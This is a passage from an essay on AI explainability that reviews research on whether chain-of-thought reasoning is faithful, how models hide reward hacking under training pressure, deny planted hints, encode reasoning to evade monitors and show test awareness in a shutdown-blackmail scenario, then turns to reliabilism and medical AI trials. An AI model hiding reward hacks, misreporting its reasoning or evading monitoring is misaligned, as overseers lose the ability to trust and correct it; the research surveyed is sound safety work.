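The professor cue has the highest rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. Presumably, many chains of thought mention the professor but present the answer as the model's own work. For example, one might read "The professor thinks B, but let me check" and then reach B by a bad argument. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether this is faithful, since it discloses the cue but misdescribes its effect.

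In some cases, the model may also have been right not to mention the cue, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer. Young tried each cue about 6,000 times. If 2% of those runs would have switched to the planted answer whatever the cue said, that would be about 120 cases per cue. This is 18% of the cases for the model's supposed earlier answer, but less than 4% for the stolen answer key. This could explain part of the low rate in the first row, but nowhere near all of it.

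Young also counted telltale words separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer that users see. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so a model that gave no reasons in its answer was following the prompt.

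Planted cues are artificial, and some newer models ignore them. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 used such cues much less than earlier models, which made the tests less informative, but argues that the tests still mostly work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a different argument each time. Something other than the stated arguments, perhaps a bias towards "yes", probably decided at least one of the answers. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but still weren't entirely faithful.

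### Leaving something out

An explanation that omits the professor may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-cue tests don't distinguish between these faults. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any explanation of it in a few sentences has to leave things out.

They first repeated the usual test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful for every model and type of cue. They then applied other tests to those supposedly unfaithful cases. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. Another altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one of the models, at least half the chains of thought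 they could test contained a step that mattered to the answer.

These results show that the text often affects the answer, but not that it correctly describes what influenced the answer. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write a bad argument for B, and the argument might then lead it to answer B. The text would pass both tests, but a reader would still be wrong about why the argument favours B. Zaman and Srivastava found that cues the text never mentions can affect the answer partly through the text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could work. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and an unmentioned cue can bias each one slightly, so that no single step looks wrong.

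Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. With the professor cue and k = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it. They take this as a sign that the model had left the cue out for lack of space rather than misreported its reasoning. But 0.9 is less than it seems. If each response mentions the cue with probability p, then

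1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9

gives p ≈ 0.13. Someone who reads a single explanation would learn about the professor only about one time in eight. The other two models stayed below 0.5 even with 16 responses, and extra responses hardly helped with cues in metadata or visual markers.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cue doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. Whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. A student who wants to follow the chemistry may not need to hear about the professor, but someone deciding whether to believe B does, because the model would have answered C without the cue. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and it would be hard to defend a notice as merely incomplete if it left out the factor that reversed the decision.

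Denying that a hint was present is harder to excuse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave the hinted answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Planted cues reveal only one influence on an answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to check the rest of an explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

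Their analysis indicated that the network instead seemed to work along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model correctly explained that the 5 came from the 6 and the 9, but it was apparently wrong about the carrying and the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes, and that it learned the explanation by imitating explanations in its training data. In Krishnan's terms, the model gave a justification for 95 instead of the cause of its output.

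Some parts of the internal account are better supported than others. The researchers traced the steps in a more readable replacement for part of Claude, not in Claude itself. The replacement had 30 million features, and they drew a graph of how those features affected one another. There is good evidence for the lookup feature. It was active for the expected pairs when they ran 10,000 addition problems, and also in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume's year is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the original model predicted 1998 instead, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does.

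The claim that the model doesn't carry the 1 is weaker, because it depends on the graph leaving out nothing important. The graph shows no carrying, but the model might carry the 1 in a way the method doesn't capture. The replacement network doesn't match the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the differences. The graph also takes the original's attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. Some of their interventions inside the network were bound to agree with the graph because of how the method works, so they rely most on changes in the model's output.

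A second case from the same work is more convincing because it combines internal analysis with a planted cue. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. When the group changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently arrived at the new one. On a similar problem with the square root of 64, which the model can calculate, it got 8 whatever the user suggested. The comparison between the two problems is strong evidence against the chain of thought even without the graph, because it requires no theory about the model's internals.

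### When training acts on the reasoning

Training can change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers want to penalise this, but if the model's written reasoning also affects its score, the model may learn to keep hacking without mentioning it.

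Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

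Anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, for example from 100 to 126, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the model still disclosed most of its hacks, but the disclosures had become a much worse guide to the total.

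Google attributes the change in wording to training pressure on the reasoning, because the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader. This is good evidence about the cause, but the run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Anthropic has also accidentally applied such pressure more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that the affected models' reasoning may give a misleading picture of them, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on that reasoning.

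Models can also fail to disclose hacks when training puts no direct pressure on their reasoning. In the 2025 Anthropic study, reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, so models had no incentive to either hide or mention a shortcut. They learned to exploit planted cues and, according to Young, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes a method that trains models to state when a cue in the prompt has influenced them. After this training, the models still learned to hack but almost always admitted it. This is useful, but it also makes the planted-cue test easier to pass, even for a model whose reports are inaccurate. The test looks only at cases where the cue changed the answer, so a model that always claimed to have followed the cue would score 100%. Evaluators should therefore also count how often a model claims to have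 followed a cue that made no difference. Zaman and Srivastava similarly worry that developers will train models to mention hints instead of to describe their reasoning accurately.

### Can a model detect its own states?

A true report could still be a lucky guess. A model that says it added 6 and 9 may be repeating what people usually say about addition, which happens to be partly true of its own calculation. To test whether models have any access to their internal states, researchers need to create a state that a model couldn't guess from the conversation.

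*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by injecting concepts. The researchers find the pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread, add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and ask whether the model notices anything. They know what they injected, so they have ground truth to check the model's answer against. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives one version of the prompt, which tells the model that the researcher can inject thoughts and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" To pass the stricter grading, the model has to report an injected thought and name the right concept or a closely related one.

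Models sometimes pass these tests. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, and models could sometimes distinguish their own earlier output from words someone else had inserted into it. But the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

A model's report about its own states can depend more on how researchers ask than on whether there is anything to report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a model processed an earlier part of the text, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model appeared to have noticed nothing. When the researchers added an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and about 0.8% without. The information had evidently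 been available to the model, so a model's denial that it notices anything is very weak evidence that it detected nothing.

This ability falls far short of explaining a decision. A model that detects a foreign pattern injected into its activations may have no access to the ordinary steps by which it adds two numbers or rejects a loan application. Those steps are part of its normal processing and may not stand out as an injected pattern does.

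Anthropic has also tried translating a model's activations into English without asking the model for a report. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes the method. One network turns an activation into a description, a second tries to recover the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him, giving ethical reasons. Its visible reasoning never raised the possibility of a test, but the translations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The translations indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model's own text hardly ever mentioned it in most of them.

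If the translations are right, the written reasoning left out something important. But another trained network wrote them, so Durán and Jongsma's question about why anyone should believe the second program applies here too. Recovering the activation from a translation is a check, since a description that carried no information about the activation would fail. It doesn't guarantee that every phrase is true, because the two networks could use wordings as a code that means something else to a reader.

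### Tasks that require writing

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a chain of thought may be informative enough for developers to monitor a model even if it isn't completely faithful, which METR considers a very high bar. METR accepts that the text can't be taken at face value, but suggests thinking of it less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad that helps with long calculations and plans. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, the steps have to appear there in some form.

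The planted cues fit this view. A model can use the cue "the professor believes B" without writing anything down. Suppose the cue instead gives the answer as the remainder when 7,391 × 48 + 2 is divided by 4. A model that can't work this out in one go has to write out the calculation to use the cue, so its use will be visible in the text. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* compared simple and complex cues across several families of models. The models secretly followed simple cues 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex cues, the rate fell back to near the baseline. This shows that the models seldom used complex cues in secret, but it is weaker evidence that they would report using them, because many may have ignored cues that took so much effort.

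Researchers can measure how much a task depends on a model's written chain of thought. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the right answer, which suggests that they hadn't needed the text. The effect varied a great deal by task. It will also change as models improve, since a stronger model can do more without writing anything down.

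Reasoning text may be hard to read even when the model needs it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text with a meaning people can't see. The Decoder reports that some of OpenAI's reasoning models used words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" far more often than normal and with obscure meanings. So far, hiding reasoning seems to make models perform worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises Google's tests as showing that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result.

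METR's argument is therefore strongest for long and difficult work, such as planning an attack on a computer network, where a monitor can look for steps that the model had to write down. It is much less useful to the lender's auditor, because a language model doesn't need to write out any steps before rejecting a loan application. The applicant's race could affect the decision and never appear in the text. The auditor would learn more by changing the race in the file and running the model again.

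## Is a good track record enough to trust a model nobody can explain?

Changing the race in an applicant's file would test the lender's model for one kind of unfairness, but not for how well it predicts who will repay. The auditor could check that from the model's track record, without an explanation of its predictions. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general already judge machine learning by its record and have become reliabilists without saying so.

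Krishnan also appeals to reliabilism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version in 1979. A child who reads the temperature off a working thermometer has a justified belief, even if she doesn't know how thermometers work. If the thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees and the room happens to be at 20 degrees, her belief is true but unjustified. She can't tell the two cases apart, so her justification depends on facts about the thermometer that she may never learn.

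One difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that people can describe the same process in several ways, each with a different success rate. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95% of guilty people and 95% of innocent people, and 1% of the population is guilty. Then 95% of its verdicts are correct, but only about 16% of its "guilty" verdicts are, because innocent people far outnumber guilty ones. A doctor faces the same problem when she must choose between a model's record on all patients and its record on patients like the one she is treating.

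### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on results without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why. Trusting explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that doctors should judge models by careful testing, as they judge drugs. If they insist on an explainable but less accurate model, some patients will go undiagnosed.

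It is unclear how often they would face that choice. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and the readable model of pneumonia deaths did slightly better than random forests.

In his 2023 paper, Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, while a diagnostic model helps make a decision. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribes it, for instance because it helped similar patients in a trial. But she could defend following a model in almost the same words. Buijsman admits that people may value a doctor's record more than her ability to give reasons.

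Grote (2023) makes a better objection in *The Allure of Simplicity*, which is that a model's results may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. The results of a drug trial often carry over to ordinary practice if the participants resembled the patients who will take the drug. A model's results also depend on the cameras, the way staff label data and the mix of patients. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade.

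### A trial with 106,000 women

London's standard is demanding, but some models have met it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while two radiologists working without it detected 73.8%. Those using AI raised no more false alarms.

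This is strong evidence, and it required no explanation of the model. The trial assigned women to each kind of screening at random, so differences between the women are unlikely to account for the result. It also tested the radiologists and the program together, so the figures already include any harm from radiologists ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice.

The purpose of detecting cancers is to help patients, though. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The rough calculation that follows assumes that the groups were the same size and that the cancers missed at screening were the ones diagnosed between screenings. For every 100 cancers in the comparison group, screening found about 74 and 26 were diagnosed later. In the AI group, about 23 were diagnosed later. Since screening with AI missed 19.5%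 of cancers, that group had about 118 in total, of which screening found 95. Screening with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers, but only about 3 fewer were diagnosed later.

Screening with AI found about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared before the next screening. The other 18 may have been caught years early, which could save lives. But some may never have caused harm, in which case those women had unnecessary treatment. Following the women for longer could help show how many were harmless, but an explanation of the model probably wouldn't.

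The trial also doesn't show how well the program would work in a country with different machines, radiologists and patients. A health service that adopts it there can't assume the Swedish figures will hold, but it could run its own trial or at least monitor the results.

A good average also doesn't show whether the model is right in a particular case, as Grote points out. Suppose 5% of patients are unusual in some way. A model that is right for 99% of the other patients but only 20% of the unusual ones is still right for about 95% overall. Researchers can find such a group by breaking down the results, but only if they think to look for it and the trial included enough of its members. A woman whose scan looks clear can learn from the trial how often screening misses cancer, but not whether she has a cancer it missed, although two radiologists couldn't tell her that either.

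Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone can't justify relying on a deep learning model, meaning a neural network with many layers. Training can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. Some fields also have so many kinds of rare cases that a test set will miss many of them. Because the models are opaque, scientists usually can't work out which will fail, or when.

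Peters would reply that all conclusions from experience carry some risk. That is true, but Duede's complaint is that nobody knows when the risk is high. His argument is strongest against relying on a score from test data that came from the same source as the training data. It is weaker against a trial in the hospitals that will use the model, because the trial samples the cases the model will be used on. Duede thinks scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, though for some reason beyond its track record.

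### More than accuracy

Durán and Jongsma, who think that explanation tools only move the problem of opacity to the tool, propose to look for such further grounds outside the model. They call their view computational reliabilism. Suppose an opaque program calculates doses of chemotherapy. Doctors are justified in believing its results if it is a reliable program, and four kinds of evidence can indicate that it is:

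- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how they built it.
- **Past implementations.** They look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the program and its results make sense.

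Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, regroups these indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and social construction. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes social construction as the social processes by which different communities come to accept a model. Durán compares a model to a microscope. People trust microscopes because of the laws of optics, because trained users know what to look for, and because other scientists can reject a bad observation.

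Durán's main example is a network that seemed very accurate. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it to tell criminals from other people using more than 1,850 ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, where 0.5 is guessing. Durán describes this score as being right about 95% of the time, but it measures how well a model ranks pairs. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing a person was a criminal because the network classified them as one, since facial traits alone are no basis for that belief.

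He is surely right about the network, but his conclusion fits poorly with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network did that with new faces, it would be reliable whatever the experts thought. It makes more sense to treat expert knowledge as evidence about whether a test score will hold up on new data. If experts know of no link between crime and the shape of a face, they should suspect that the network is relying on something else, as the COVID-19 models relied on the letters on the X-rays.

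People could raise this objection without looking inside the network, because everyone knew that its only input was faces. The pneumonia models are a harder case because their 46 inputs were all medically reasonable, so an expert who saw only the list would have found nothing wrong. Doctors could object to the asthma rule only after learning what a model did with asthma. Experts therefore sometimes need an explanation of a model before they can apply their knowledge to it. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they add transparency to their indicators. In one passage they even call transparency necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

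Grote objects that the indicators are too vague to apply, because nobody has said how accurate or robust a medical model must be. He also thinks the formal definition of reliability is too weak. It requires only that a reliable model's results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that got lucky, so a model slightly better than a terrible predecessor might pass. Durán and Jongsma reply to their critics that more indicators can be added and that the indicators provide different degrees of trust. This makes their view more plausible but doesn't give a hospital a threshold, which would still require something like the Swedish trial.

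They also accept that trusting a result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can believe the program and say they are putting safety first.

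### Could the judge have written the rules?

If experts know enough to judge a model's reasons, perhaps they could have written the rules themselves. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) concludes from this that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

Buijsman replies that recognising good reasons is much easier than writing rules, and this argument is even stronger for bad reasons. A bank's staff may all agree that a loan should never depend on race, but knowing this hardly helps them predict repayment.

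Robbins also points out that many models make no decision that calls for an explanation. His example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He says it can't do harm, because at worst it misses a case the operator would have missed anyway. But this assumes that operators will keep listening as carefully as before. If they start to rely on the program, they may miss cases they used to catch.

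Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, separates outputs people can check from those they can't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy, and Robbins sees no ethical reason to ask for an explanation as well. If a program picks a candidate for a job, nobody can check whether a rejected candidate would have been better.

The distinction is useful, but the mole case fits only partly on the first side. Doctors biopsy moles that look dangerous, so they check the program's positive results much more often than its negative ones. A patient with a missed melanoma may find out too late. Lending has a similar gap. A bank learns whether the people it accepted repay, but never whether the people it refused would have, so its auditor would have a track record only for the loans it made.

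Robbins doesn't think explanations can fill such gaps. He compares an explanation tool to someone who translates from a language nobody else knows, so nobody can check the translation. This is too pessimistic, since an auditor can test some explanations by changing an input and running the model again. But Robbins is right that some patterns have no good translation, and the auditor may not know which ones she has missed.

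### Good advice, bad decisions

In his 2026 paper, Buijsman challenges reliabilists while granting, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. He points out that a model seldom produces an outcome alone. In high-stakes settings, a person usually reads the output and makes the decision, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The quality of the decisions therefore depends on whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

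People often don't follow the advice of an accurate AI system. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants answered, saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They earned extra money for each correct answer. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the advice and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

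The stubbornness Buijsman blames can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the system was right on 86% of the reviews people saw and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. If they had changed their minds in a random 28% of the disagreements, their accuracy would have risen to about 64%, because the system was usually right when they disagreed. Either people gave in too often when the system was wrong, or the experiment included more of its mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests. In both cases, the system's 86% accuracy was a poor guide to how well people would do with its help.

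Telling people how accurate a model is doesn't ensure that they trust it the right amount. In a study by Yin and colleagues, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time. Seeing the model's results affected agreement somewhat more, but people who had seen it get only 55% right still agreed with it about 75% of the time.

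Relying on a model too much can be as harmful as relying on it too little. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, apparently because they trusted the better system to do the work. The study, as Buijsman describes it, compares two systems, so it doesn't show that either group would have done better alone.

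Experience in recruiting or with AI improved recruiters' results with the weaker system but worsened them with the stronger one, and especially with a system that was always right. Experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only if the system makes mistakes they can catch.

In another study, 758 consultants worked alone or with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. On business problems for which GPT-4 lacked some of the context, those who used it gave answers that were 23% worse. A short training session increased the drop to 29%, compared with 16% for those who used GPT-4 without training. Current models are far more capable and would get more of these problems right, but Dell'Acqua's result suggests that better models could also make people less careful about the mistakes that remain.

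In Spatola's experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave one group only answers and another group answers with explanations. The answers-only group relied on it more. When the chatbot's accuracy fell, people kept relying on it as much as before, and those who had relied on it more while it was accurate did worse overall. An auditor who checked only the chatbot's early record would have approved of the reliance that later hurt people's performance.

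None of this counts against the mammography trial, which measured what radiologists achieved with the program. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results, people who care only about outcomes have no reason to reject it. He argues against inferring good decisions from a model's own accuracy, which is a more common kind of evidence than a trial of this size. But Spatola's result suggests that such trials should be repeated, because radiologists may become less careful after years of using a good program.

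### Explanations that didn't help, and some that did

Buijsman cites four studies in which explanations did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on a model or their overall performance. The explanations, shown along with the model's output, gave either the importance of each feature or a counterfactual. This counts against Krishnan's suggestion that people can reconcile their opinion with a model's once they know which features it used.

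Even experts may struggle to use explanations of a model's output. Robbins reports a study in which charts of SHAP scores confused people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning, and didn't improve their classifications. Grote cites evidence that people find it hard to spot errors even in fairly simple, readable models, because there is too much information to take in. He also mentions a study in which saliency maps taught medical students to look at parts of an image they would otherwise have ignored, but it remained unclear whether the students then made fewer wrong diagnoses.

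Buijsman defends explanation in principle. In these studies, people who saw explanations were also no better at predicting what the model would do. He takes this to mean that they didn't understand it, so the studies can't show what real understanding would achieve. This is a reasonable point, but it is little help to a hospital that has to choose among existing tools. His position is also hard to test, because he could attribute any failure to a lack of understanding.

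A few designs have worked better. Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by de Jong and colleagues, in which the explanations made the answer easier to check, and people relied less on wrong advice and performed better overall. Such explanations might help because they save the user work. If a program gives only the correct exit from a maze, a user has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it draws the route, she can trace it with a finger. A list of important features is more like the exit alone, because checking it takes as much work as making the decision without help.

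The drawn route is useful because it is easy to check against the maze, so it would help even if the program had found the exit by some other method. A chain of thought that contains a valid proof is useful for the same reason. High-stakes decisions often have nothing comparable to check an explanation against. For example, a loan officer can't use any list of facts about an applicant to verify that the applicant will repay.

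### What people are owed

If an opaque model made exactly the same loan decisions as a transparent procedure, reliabilists would have no reason to prefer either one. Buijsman discusses three philosophers who think applicants would still lose something under the opaque model.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their own interests. The forward-looking part is using knowledge of the rules to pursue one's goals. For example, a loan applicant who knows that high card balances count against her can pay them down before she applies. The backward-looking part is holding someone to account for a mistake or an unfair decision. If the lender has confused her with another customer, she needs to know what information it used about her before she can object.

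Vaassen argues that opaque decisions can undermine autonomy. People shape their lives by working out what will follow from their choices, and they can't do this if important decisions about them follow rules that nobody can tell them. Lazar argues that those who use AI systems to make decisions about others hold power over them, and that in a democracy this power has to be legitimate as well as beneficial. On his view, people would be entitled to an explanation even if the system served the common good perfectly.

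These arguments don't depend on any claim about accuracy, so a better track record can't address them. One response is to explain the system as a whole, as Buijsman (in earlier work) and Loi and colleagues have proposed. An institution would publish what its model is for, what developers trained it to optimise, how often it fails and for whom. This would let people object to the lender's use of the model, but it wouldn't help an applicant find the mistake in her own case.

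In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen argue that explainability should not become a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, until it meets certain conditions. They say current methods often fail these conditions and possibly can't meet them. Robbins, equally doubtful, compares an explanation tool to an outside committee that sees the applications and the name of the person hired, then guesses at the hiring committee's reasons without speaking to its members.

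Both objections concern the supply of explanations, not the need for them. A borrower who spends a year paying off her credit cards because of a false explanation is worse off than if the lender had told her nothing. The procedural arguments therefore support a right to a faithful explanation, and tests of attribution methods and chains of thought give little reason to think software can provide one on demand. An institution that accepts these arguments may have to make its decisions in a way that a person can explain.

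### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Robbins made a similar suggestion in 2019. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but if she starts to dance, he accepts "I don't know" as an answer. People require children to explain particular acts, usually harmful ones, rather than to be explainable in general, and Robbins thinks they should treat AI the same way.

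He inferred that opaque models must stay out of decisions that need explaining. Buijsman's weaker demand, that a person be able to explain the decision without referring to the model, rules out the common arrangement in which a model recommends a decision and an employee approves it. It allows arrangements in which the model does a different job from the person. He gives three examples:

| Setting | What the model does | What people do |
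|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty | Doctors run the tests and make the diagnosis |
| Breast screening | Reads each scan independently of a single radiologist | The hospital does further tests if either of them flags a scan |
| Health insurance | Approves claims that score above a threshold | Employees assess all other claims without AI and explain any refusal |

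Nobody in these arrangements has to accept or reject a proposed decision, so the model's advice can't tempt them as it tempted the recruiters. The screening design also differs in this way from the Swedish trial of 106,000 women, in which radiologists used AI for their own readings. In a separate Swedish study, the screening design detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved a great deal of work. At the insurance company, employees pay many of the claims that the model didn't approve, which suggests they don't treat a low score as a rejection.

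The proposal is attractive because it asks for something people can already do, but a model can influence a decision without appearing in the explanation. For example, a doctor might truthfully explain that she ruled out sepsis because three tests were negative, when a fourth test that the model failed to suggest would have been positive. In breast screening, if only the model flags a scan, the hospital can't explain why it called the woman back without mentioning the model. Buijsman replies that the final diagnosis doesn't depend on the model, but he acknowledges that false alarms can have serious consequences.

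The lender could copy the insurance company. Its model would approve the applications with the highest scores, and employees would decide the rest without seeing the scores. The employees could then give every refused applicant their actual reasons. But suppose the model gives white applicants higher scores than Black applicants with the same finances. More of the white applicants would get loans automatically, while similar Black applicants would go to employees, who would refuse some of them. The lender would be discriminating even if it explained every refusal accurately. To discover this, the auditor would have to examine the model's approvals, which nobody had asked the lender to explain.

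## What should researchers aim for instead?

The auditor's job would be much easier if the lender had to use a model that anyone could read. Cynthia Rudin thinks people should use such models for important decisions. Others would accept shorter explanations, or none, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much of a large network anyone needs to understand. These goals require different kinds of ground truth and can fail in different ways.

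| Goal | What it promises | Ground truth it needs | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build readable models | Anyone can see how the model reached a decision | Real outcomes, to check the model's accuracy | Every readable model is much less accurate than an opaque one |
| Give short explanations that predict the model | People can judge whether a decision was justified | The model's outputs on further cases | The explanation predicts the wrong outputs |
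| Accept opaque models where they are useful | People benefit without waiting for an explanation | Results that users can check | Users don't notice serious errors |
| Reverse-engineer the network | Researchers can find faults, such as deception, that ordinary tests miss | The steps the network carries out | Parts that the explanation leaves out turn out to matter |
| Solve safety problems with whatever works | Tools for making current and future models safer | Results on a measurable task | Success on the task doesn't carry over to the real problem |

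### Models that need no explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be a readable version of the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must misdescribe the model somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and that person cannot tell.

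It isn't enough for an explanation to agree with the model's outputs either. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

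In arguing that explanations must be wrong, Rudin treats incomplete explanations as incorrect ones. "Your score would have been lower with one fewer arrest" can be exactly true of a model with a billion weights, and anyone with access can confirm it by running the model again with that change. The sentence can't replace the model, because it covers only one person and one change. Rudin's argument works against methods like LIME, which substitute a simple formula for the model across a whole group of cases, but it doesn't show that every short statement about an opaque model is false.

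Rudin also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, given data from Florida, produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for just three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The two models made each kind of error at similar rates. The shorter model is also easier to use correctly. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a 130-entry form contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

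CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

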